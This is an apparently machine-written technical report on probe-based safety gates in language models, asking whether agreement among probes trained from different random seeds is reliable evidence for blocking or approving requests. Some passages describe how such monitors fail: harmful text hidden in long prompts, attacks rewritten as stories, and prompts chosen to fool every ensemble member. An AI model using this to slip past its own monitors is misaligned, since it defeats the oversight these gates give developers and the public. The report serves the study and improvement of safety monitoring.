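# Whether agreement among probes trained from different random seeds is trustworthy evidence for AI safety decisions

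## What is a probe-based safety gate, and what is a seed ensemble supposed to add?

A probe-based safety gate is a filter that uses a language model's internal state to decide whether to allow a request, block it or send it for closer review. AI companies run these gates alongside their public models to prevent misuse, mainly help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The gate relies on a probe, a very small classifier that turns the model's internal state into a score. Probes make mistakes, and a score alone gives little indication of when. One remedy that takes little compute is to train the probe several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and to treat agreement among the copies as a measure of confidence. It is uncertain whether that agreement can be trusted, especially for requests unlike those in the training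 data.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector of several thousand numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe takes these vectors as its input, and training adjusts only the probe, never the language model underneath. In the simplest version, the linear probe, training finds one weight for each number in the activation vector x, plus a constant b. The score is

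z = w·x + b

where w·x means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. A z of −2.2 becomes 0.10, a z of 0 becomes 0.50 and a z of 2.2 becomes 0.90. Since a request has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, and the plainest rule is the average.

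A non-linear probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it can detect combinations of features that no weighted sum can express. An attention probe learns how much each token should count and takes a weighted average across tokens.

The sigmoid doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they chose the cases closest to the median score for a second opinion, rather than those closest to the nominal midpoint of 0.5.

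Probes are popular because they use activations the language model has to compute anyway, so they add almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion. Five probes would still need thousands of times less computation than that second model, which is much of the appeal of an ensemble.

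### Three actions and two errors

The gate is the rule that turns a score into an action. It can approve (let the request through), veto (block it) or abstain (hand it to a stronger classifier or a person). It errs when it approves a harmful request, which is missed harm, or blocks a benign one, which is a false veto. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests approved, and the false-veto rate is the share of benign requests blocked. Because harmful requests are rare, equal rates mean very unequal numbers of errors. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a missed-harm rate of 10% lets 10 harmful requests through, while a false-veto rate of only 0.1% blocks about 1,000 benign ones.

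Abstaining counts as neither type of error, so a gate that abstained on everything would have zero for both error rates but would be useless. The two rates therefore mean little without the share of traffic on which the gate abstains.

False vetoes often occur because common ways of combining token scores let a few high-scoring words dominate the result. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in biology and chemistry. Legitimate experts in these fields use the same vocabulary as people planning harm, so a harmless discussion of a pathogen can set off the alarm. Adding benign expert text to the training data had not fixed this in earlier probes. The researchers changed the training objective so that several stretches of text had to support a verdict of harm, and detection at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate improved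 by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes.

Keeping false alarms rare, however, can make a probe miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on detecting high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught about 43% of these conversations, and the best LLM monitor caught about 55%. They judged that neither the probes nor most of the LLM monitors were good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe looked much more useful as a first filter, followed by a better check.

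### The Gemini cascade

Google DeepMind describes that arrangement in detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. In their experiments, they also combined a probe with an LLM prompted to judge the request, which needs far more compute than the probe.

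The rule has two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade approves the request as benign if the score is at or below the lower threshold, and vetoes it as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score falls in between, the probe abstains and the cascade calls the LLM, whose answer is final. A simple way to set the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of a single cut-off. Kramár and colleagues also searched over all pairs of thresholds, which allows unequal distances when one kind of error is worse than the other.

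The paper compares classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a benign question about security counts less than half as much as a miss. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe alone had 2.64%. Sending 8% of requests to Flash and relying on the probe for the rest gave a lower error than either alone. Elsewhere the paper reports that such a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from different thresholds, since sending 8% of requests to Flash would by itself cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all.

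The gain is less certain than it sounds because most of the error bars overlap. The cost curves also make the best point look slightly better than it is, because they come from sweeping the thresholds and plotting the results on test data. The share of attacks missed can be much higher than the weighted error of about 2%. Flash and the selected probe each missed 8.58% of short attacks. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, Flash missed about 21% and the probe about 42%.

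A single probe's score triggers the call to the LLM when it falls between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds but kept only the best one, so the spread across seeds does not affect the deferral. The median rule of McKenzie and colleagues does not use that spread either, and neither does the monitor in *Beyond Linear Probes*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. That monitor is a polynomial that computes further terms only when the first few leave a request ambiguous.

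### What other developers run

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic gave their probe a single threshold and no power to refuse an exchange by itself. An exchange that scores above the threshold goes to a fine-tuned LLM classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines whether it is refused. For a month from December 2025, they ran this system in shadow on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and passed the other 94.5% on its score alone. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. It cost about a fortieth as much as running one LLM classifier on everything. Because a harmful exchange that scores low never reaches the better classifier, the probe most needs to be right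 about the exchanges it passes.

This system is also an ensemble, but it combines two different kinds of classifier. On a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), the probe's scores correlated less with the LLM classifier's than two LLM classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the probe and the LLM classifier to this difference. Probes that differ only in their random seed have far fewer sources of difference.

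In July 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when a classifier detects a suspicious pattern in the activations, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it resume. Abstaining here means a short delay. Activation classifiers are also part of the first tier of a wider monitoring system, which passes flagged conversations to a reasoning model. On a deliberately hard test set, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the safeguards for the company's next model as built on the same stack.

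Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced cyber-specific probes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They wrote that the company might block traffic in real time and that this would cause friction for legitimate security research. Claude Fable 5, launched in June, used another variant, in which a weaker model answers the requests that classifiers flag. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests, but it did not say whether any of these classifiers were probes. The trade outlet SecurityBrief UK described the model's wide "safety margin", meaning that the gate may block a prompt when the classifiers cannot establish clearly enough that it is safe.

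In none of these published accounts does disagreement between seeds decide anything. The case for using it has to come from elsewhere.

### Five probes instead of one

A seed ensemble is a set of probes that share training data, features and architecture but start from different random seeds. The hope is that the probes will agree when the training data determine the answer and disagree when the data leave it open, because the starting weights should then have more influence. This report tests the inference that an answer is safe to act on if the probes agree.

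Even if probes trained from different seeds agree wherever the training data settle the answer, their agreement is a sign that the data settled it only if they also reliably disagree where the data don't. If they can agree in those cases too, a unanimous ensemble may be no better informed than one probe.

There are several ways to measure disagreement among probes. In an invented example that illustrates them, five probes each score two inputs, and a score of 0.5 or above counts as a vote for "harmful".

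| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 |
| Mean score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.098 |
| Votes for "harmful" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Entropy of the mean score | 0.469 bits | 1.000 bits |
| Mean of the members' entropies | 0.467 bits | 0.674 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.002 bits | 0.326 bits |

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. On input A the distances are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the squares sum to 0.001 and the variance is a fifth of that, 0.0002. The variance on input B is about 500 times larger. The vote share is cruder because it records only which side of the cut-off each score falls on. Scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51 split three to two, although they hardly differ.

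Mutual information is the entropy of the mean score minus the average entropy of the members' own scores, which leaves the uncertainty due to disagreement between members. The entropy of a score p, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measures how uncertain the score is, from zero at p = 0 or 1 to one bit at p = 0.5. On input B, the mean score is 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. The members' own entropies average 0.674 bits, so the mutual information is 0.326 bits. If all five members had scored exactly 0.5, the mutual information would have been zero even though every member was as uncertain as possible. A gate therefore needs the mean score as well, because a measure of disagreement alone can't distinguish shared uncertainty from shared confidence.

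Input B also shows what an ensemble could add to a cascade like Gemini's. A gate that ran only the first probe would get a score of 0.05 and probably approve. With only the fifth, it would get 0.90 and might well veto. Neither score looks doubtful on its own, so the doubt is visible only when the scores are compared. Some of this benefit comes from averaging alone, though, because the mean of 0.50 would fall in the middle band and send the input to the LLM even if no one measured the spread.

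### Ignorance, and two kinds of change

The ensemble is supposed to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data or a better model. For example, if a probe's training set contains almost no requests written in a cipher, its output on such a request is close to a guess, but a few hundred labelled examples might fix that. More examples would not help with a request to find the weak points of a login page that doesn't say whose page it is, because defenders and attackers write the same words.

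Lack of knowledge matters most when the traffic stops resembling the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its correct label stays the same. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts that hid equally harmful requests among whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones.

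Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and 899,900 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Training the probe from a new seed changes its weights but not the averaging, so there is little reason to expect even one of five copies to flag the prompt. Other ways of combining token scores produce false alarms instead. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

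Under concept shift, the rule changes even if the inputs look familiar. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. With Fable 5, it decided that this might no longer be enough, and for the time being it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. An ordinary question about viral shells that was acceptable under the old rule could therefore be off limits under the new one. Five probes trained on the old labels would probably all approve the question, and they would all be wrong under the new rule.

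## What does changing only the seed change in a trained probe?

Changing only the seed can leave a linear probe unchanged. Some training procedures reach the same weights from every starting point, so five seeds produce the same probe five times. Others leave part of the random initial weights in the final weights, and in simple cases a short calculation shows exactly which part.

The seed can set a probe's starting weights, the order in which training goes through the examples, and sometimes which examples go into the training set. In a replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one number sets both the train/test split and the starting weights, so the variation across its three seeds mixes the effects of both. Those probes might disagree just because they learned from different examples. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues computed every update from the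 whole training set in their experiments on Gemini. This left no order of examples to shuffle, so a new seed mainly changed the starting weights.

### A penalty leaves one solution

Many linear probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) + (λ/2)|w|²

where y is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a benign one, |w| is the length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The constant b can count as one more weight, on an activation that always equals 1.)

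The first term is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two weight vectors is never above the average of its values at the two ends. The penalty is strictly convex, and halfway between w₁ and w₂ it is below the average by (λ/8)|w₁ − w₂|². If two seeds reached the lowest possible loss at different weights, the point halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. There is therefore only one optimum, and *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that for convex models in general, it makes no difference where the optimisation starts.

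Every seed therefore gives the same probe. Variance, split votes and mutual information are zero on every input, including requests in a cipher and attacks that the probe gets wrong. Real solvers stop slightly short of the optimum, so a tiny spread may remain, but it reflects only the solver's tolerance. If each run stops once the gradient's norm is below ε, the weights of two runs differ by at most 2ε/λ.

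Standard software returns a result for each seed even if the seed had no effect, so five runs with different seeds may look like five confirmations when they are the same fit repeated.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Without a penalty, the number of training examples matters. A linear probe that averages over tokens receives each prompt as a single vector. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts, so those vectors can span at most 3,175 independent directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation vector, at least 921 independent directions would have no training data.

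Squared loss is the easiest case to work through. The loss is ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and one step of gradient descent with step size α is

w ← w − α Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each update is a weighted sum of the training activations xᵢ, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. Now split the starting weights w₀ into a part inside the span and a part u₀ at right angles to it. Inside the span the loss is strictly convex, and with a suitable step size gradient descent converges to a single solution w*, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Nothing ever changes u₀. The finished weights are

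w = w* + u₀

which is the result that *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) derives for linear regression with more parameters than data points. It follows that the score of a new input x is w*·x + u₀·x. Let x⊥ be the component of x outside the span. Since u₀ has no component inside the span, u₀·x equals w₀·x⊥. If each starting weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ², then

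variance across seeds at x = σ² |x⊥|²

The labels do not appear in this formula, so randomly reassigning "harmful" and "benign" across the training set and retraining would produce exactly the same disagreement on every input. The spread measures how far an input points away from the training activations, multiplied by a number σ that the developer chose, so doubling σ doubles the standard deviation on every input. With σ = 0, the weights never leave the span of the training activations, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, and every run ends at w*.

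An ensemble is also an inefficient way to get this number, because anyone with the training activations can compute |x⊥| directly. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from five seeds will fall between about 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases. Averaging the members' scores adds little, since the average over many seeds approaches w*·x, the score of the single probe that starts from zero. Once the training activations span every dimension, x⊥ is zero for all inputs and the disagreement vanishes again, with or without a penalty.

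### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the training activations vary only in dimensions 1 and 2, and gradient descent has learned the weights (2, 0) for them. Dimension 1 might track attack vocabulary and dimension 2 the style of a story. The training set contained some stories, but style never helped predict the label. Dimension 3 is a feature absent from training, such as an unfamiliar file format. The starting weights have a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, and a positive score means "harmful".

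A new harmful request presents the attack as a story and avoids the usual vocabulary. Its activations are (−1, 1.5, 0), so its score is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1.5 = −2. Because it has no component in dimension 3, probes from every seed give exactly −2, and all of them misclassify the request.

A benign request in the unfamiliar format has activations (−1, 0, 3). Its average score is also −2, but each seed adds 3 times its own leftover weight in dimension 3, so the standard deviation of the score across seeds is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. With normally distributed starting weights, about 95% of seeds give scores between −2.6 and −1.4, or between 0.07 and 0.20 after the sigmoid.

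| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (−1, 1.5, 0) | (−1, 0, 3) |
| Mean score | −2 | −2 |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 0 | 0.3 |
| Verdict | benign (wrong) | benign (right) |

A gate that abstained when the spread exceeded, say, 0.1 would approve the attack and send the benign request for review. A gate that only counted votes would treat both the same, because the benign request's mean is more than six standard deviations below zero.

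This example is constructed so that the ensemble fails. If the harmful request had also had a large component in dimension 3, the ensemble would have flagged it. But it would have done so because the direction was new, and an attack can be new even in a direction that the training data cover well, simply by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

Bayesian regression offers a useful contrast here, since it also produces a spread for each input. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights and narrows it as data come in. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use it to estimate when a language model's answer is wrong. Take a direction in which the squares of the training activations sum to S. With label noise of variance s² and a prior variance of τ², the remaining variance of the weight in that direction is

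1 / (S/s² + 1/τ²)

The Bayesian variance shrinks with more data but never reaches zero while the labels are noisy. Seed variance is zero for any positive S, and the Bayesian formula gives the same result when s² goes to zero. The seed ensemble therefore behaves like a Bayesian model with label noise set to zero.

Noise in the labels would have given the harmful request in the example some uncertainty, though possibly not enough. With s = τ = 1, S = 99 in dimension 1, S = 9 in dimension 2, and the two dimensions uncorrelated, uncertainty in the weights gives the harmful request's score a standard deviation of about 0.48, compared with 3.0 for the benign request. The benign request still has the larger standard deviation, which is the wrong order.

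### Logistic loss and unfinished training

Probes usually train on logistic loss. With more dimensions than examples, a linear rule can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic loss without a penalty then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights of a separating rule always lowers it. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. Adding a penalty and shrinking it to zero leads to the same solution, according to *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (2022).

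The part of the starting weights outside the span, u₀, survives here too. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that updates stay in the span for a broad range of losses, because the loss depends on the weights only through their products with the training activations. Training therefore leaves u₀ unchanged while the part of the weights inside the span grows. If longer training on the same data moved the benign request's mean score from −2 to −10, the standard deviation of 0.3 from u₀ would not change, but after the sigmoid 95% of the seeds would lie between 0.00002 and 0.00008. The ensemble would then appear to agree almost perfectly on measures that use probabilities.

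Stopping early has the opposite effect. For squared loss, the formula for gradient descent in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) implies that a direction with sum of squares S keeps a fraction (1 − αS)^k of its starting weight after k steps. After a thousand steps, 0.004% remains if αS = 0.01 and 37% remains if αS = 0.001. Early stopping thus turns an all-or-nothing measure into a graded one, with some disagreement in directions that the training data cover thinly. A graded measure is closer to what a gate needs. If dimension 2 in the example were thinly covered, with αS = 0.001, it would give the harmful request a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 0.37 × 1.5 = 0.055, which is above zero but still far below 0.3.

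In practice, linear probes are often unfinished in this sense. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, trained linear probes to detect seizures in brain-wave recordings, with ten passes over the data and five seeds. They measured ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, here multiplied by 100. On the features of one frozen encoder, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 92.00 with a standard error of 0.04. On another encoder, the standard error was ten times as large, at 0.4, but those probes had learned almost nothing, with a mean of 55.0 where chance would give 50.

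Kramár and colleagues found something similar on public text-classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median ROC-AUC of about 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work, and they attributed the gap to a training set-up tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe also gained more than any other architecture from picking its best seed, 0.014 compared with 0.007 for an attention probe. A gain from picking the best seed can be a sign of poor training, and fixing the training would remove some of the disagreement between seeds.

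### Weight decay and Adam

A penalty in the recipe does not guarantee that training gets close to the single optimum. Weight decay multiplies the weights by slightly less than one at each step. Its cumulative effect depends on the decay rate λ times the sum of all the learning rates. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) use this product to measure how fast training erases the initialization. The part u₀ shrinks by a factor of about e raised to minus this product.

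Kramár and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.003 and 1,000 steps. The product of these three values is 0.0003, so at a constant learning rate, weight decay would have removed about 0.03% of u₀ by the end of training. Removing half would take more than two million steps. The convexity argument describes where such a probe would eventually converge, but the probe that a developer deploys may still carry nearly all of its random start outside the span.

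Das and colleagues tested the clock on nine-layer image classifiers. They varied the scale of the starting weights and averaged over ten seeds at each scale, so they measured sensitivity to scale, not disagreement between seeds. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between scales, even though every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Extending training to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap. With a higher learning rate and an explicit penalty, the gap was 17.4 points at a clock reading of 0.94 and less than one point at a reading of 4.7. The Adam optimiser cut the original gap to 4.3 points without weight decay.

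Adam's updates to a linear probe can leave the span of the training activations, because Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. For a single training activation (3, 1), the gradient points along (3, 1), but Adam's first step points along (1, 1) or its opposite. The exact formula for the variance therefore no longer holds. However, the gradient still depends only on the part of the weights inside the span. Two probes whose starting weights differ only outside the span get identical gradients, and therefore identical updates, at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. With normally distributed starting weights, σ²|x⊥|² therefore becomes a lower limit on the variance across seeds. Only weight decay reduces that limit, at the slow rate just described.

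### Non-linear probes

The convexity argument fails for a probe with a hidden layer. For example, a tiny network might compute the score a × b × x, where a and b are trainable weights. If the correct score is x, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives every input a score of zero. Training with different seeds can therefore produce different weights.

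These two solutions still give identical scores, so different weights alone do not imply disagreement. Networks trained from different seeds disagree when they fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a network has learned the score x + v × max(0, x − 1). The second term and its gradient are zero on every training example, so v keeps its random starting value. On a new input x = 3, the term becomes 2v, so the score depends on the seed.

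A linear probe trained to convergence on the same one-dimensional data could not disagree about x = 3, because that input lies inside the span. Non-linear probes can therefore react to familiar directions at unfamiliar values or in unfamiliar combinations, which is where the linear ensemble failed in the example above. This is the best reason to expect something from a seed ensemble, although nothing forces v to differ enough between seeds, or to differ on the inputs that the probe gets wrong. (A theory of very wide networks, which treats them as linear models on random features, makes the expected spread precise.)

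The largest published test of seeds on a safety probe is the one by Kramár and colleagues. They trained each architecture from 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest loss on validation data, and compared it with the median seed on test data that differed from the training data in several ways. The loss is the weighted error described earlier, so 0.026 corresponds to the selected probe's 2.64%. Results for five of the architectures show how much the seed's importance varies:

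| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention in short windows (selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across all architectures, and by 0.003 for the median architecture. Changing the architecture had a larger effect. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best architecture, with a median seed for each, lowered the loss by almost 0.04. Kramár and colleagues describe this as more than 13 times the gain from choosing the seed, based on the 0.003 figure. It is about five times the average gain of 0.008. They advise searching over architectures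 first and still training several seeds.

The seeds differ most in the last column. The best seed on the test data often did much better than the seed chosen on validation data, and for the attention probe it had about half the loss. Part of this gap is luck, because the best seed was selected from 100 using the test results themselves. Still, seeds that looked similar on validation data evidently behaved differently once the inputs changed. An ensemble needs such differences for its disagreement to be informative about those inputs.

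The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores afterwards. The seed hardly matters when scores are averaged over all tokens, but when the highest moving average is used, the best seed has little more than half the loss of the median one. The variance formula suggests a reason. The probes were trained on whole-prompt averages, and the activations around a single token may point much further outside the span of those averages. Averaging over a prompt cancels most of the resulting noise, whereas taking the maximum selects the most extreme score. If this explanation is right, a developer can raise or lower an ensemble's disagreement by changing how token scores are combined, without retraining any of its members.

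Two seeds with the same loss may make different mistakes, so these figures don't show how often the seeds disagree on individual prompts, or whether those are the prompts the probes get wrong. Kramár and colleagues did not report either. Each seed's loss also depends on a threshold chosen for that seed, so some of the variation in loss may come from differences in the threshold.

### One probe, different arithmetic

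A probe's classification of a prompt can also change while its weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Graphics processors often change that order with the batch size, the number of requests they process together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how many other requests are processed with it.

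*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the numerical precision (one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats), then counted how many individual verdicts changed. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts flipped, or about one in 1,300. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's reply, 2.8% flipped.

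Most of that increase came from changes in the text. A rounding difference occasionally makes the model choose a different word, and the two replies diverge from there. Where the replies had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts at token 20 flipped, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. Rounding poses little risk to a gate that checks prompts before the model answers, at least on easy tasks like these. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding, because they work at low false-alarm rates and on harder cases that lie closer to the decision boundary.

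Khatri trained each probe only once and had no seed baseline, so these rates can't be compared directly with the effect of changing the seed. At token 20, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points even though 2.8% of verdicts changed, because flips in one direction cancelled flips in the other. Small differences in loss between the Gemini seeds could likewise hide changes in individual verdicts.

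Rounding also causes instability that a seed ensemble is poorly suited to detect. All the probes use activations from the same run of the language model, so a rounding difference affects them all at once. If their weights are nearly the same, their scores shift together, and five probes can all give one verdict in the first run and the opposite verdict in the second.

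## Do deep ensembles measure ignorance or something else?

Most support for treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance comes from deep ensembles, whose members are complete neural networks trained from different seeds. These ensembles become less certain on unfamiliar data, but later experiments and theory suggest that their disagreement mostly measures how far a larger network's answer would differ. Their disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the members share.

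### The original case

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which approximate a probability distribution over a network's weights. The average of the members' predicted probabilities could express higher uncertainty on examples from unknown distributions. The method also scaled to ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs.

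Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared a large set of uncertainty methods on data that had shifted away from the training set. Adjusting a network's probabilities after training, a common way to calibrate them, fell short under shift, but some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offered an explanation. Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers from different seeds and counted how often two of them gave an image different labels. The weight vectors from any two seeds were almost at right angles, and every pair disagreed about equally often. But checkpoints saved during a single run made similar predictions. So did networks made by randomly varying the weights around one finished solution, even when the weights had moved a long way. Training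 from a new seed therefore seemed to find a different solution, while varying the weights around an existing one did not.

This fitted the hope that members agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. But an ensemble can also become less certain because each member is less certain, even if the members don't disagree more.

### Separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty

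Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

U = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the prediction gives to class i. U is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities,

U of the average prediction = variance among members + average U of the members

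where the variance is summed over the classes. The identity holds because the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance.

The five invented probes scored input B at 0.05, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. Their average is 0.5 for "harmful" and 0.5 for "benign", so U is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The probes' individual values of U average 0.304. The remaining 0.196 is the variance summed over the two classes, 0.098 for each.

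Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and three on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers compared the members' predictions on familiar test images and on shifted ones, including newly collected photographs, pictures of the same categories from another source, and images with artificial blur or fog. If the members disagree because the training data no longer constrain them, the variance of their predictions should be higher on shifted images than on familiar images with the same average uncertainty across members.

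When the individual networks were equally uncertain, ensemble variance was nearly identical on familiar and shifted images. The differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Variance did rise overall under shift, as earlier work had found, but this was because the shifted sets contained more images on which the individual networks were unsure. The networks' own probabilities therefore already provided almost all of the ensemble's evidence that the data had changed.

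Not all uncertainty estimates behave this way. When Abe and colleagues ran exact Bayesian inference on a simple model, variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they accounted for noise. They concluded that networks trained from different seeds are not a faithful sample from a Bayesian distribution, and warned against relying on ensemble diversity to measure uncertainty when the correct answers are unknown. However, they only compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Among images on which the members are equally uncertain, the ensemble may still be wrong more often on those with higher variance.

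Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried using disagreement directly as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and showed them nine sets of images from outside those categories. For each measure of uncertainty, they set a threshold that classified 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) correctly and recorded how much of the other group it got wrong:

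| Measure | Average error over nine sets | Error on iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information among five networks | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Average entropy of five networks | 57.5% | 52.3% |

Disagreement alone did worse than a single network's entropy at detecting unfamiliar images, partly because members can't disagree strongly when each is unsure. In a two-class problem, U can't exceed 0.5, so if the members' own U averages 0.45, the variance between them is at most 0.05. The networks were individually unsure on most of the unfamiliar images, so entropy detected these images well, while mutual information, which measures disagreement, detected them poorly.

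Averaging the entropies of five networks still reduced the error. According to Xia and Bouganis, the networks all detect unfamiliar images but make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. This explanation doesn't assume that the ensemble measures ignorance.

Mutual information did best on only one of the nine sets, ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network had misclassified them with high confidence. This exception matters for a safety gate because attackers also look for inputs that a classifier gets confidently wrong. But an image chosen to fool one network may not fool others trained from different seeds. An attacker who can test prompts against the whole ensemble would keep the ones that fool every member, and disagreement would be low on those prompts.

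### What a larger network would change

Variance measures how much an ensemble gains from averaging its members' predictions, even if it isn't a specific signal of unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues started from the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). The averaged prediction's Brier score is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance. On input B, the five members' scores average 0.696 and the averaged prediction scores 0.5, a gain of 0.196. The gain is the same whether the correct label is "harmful" or "benign", so a developer can compute it without knowing the answer.

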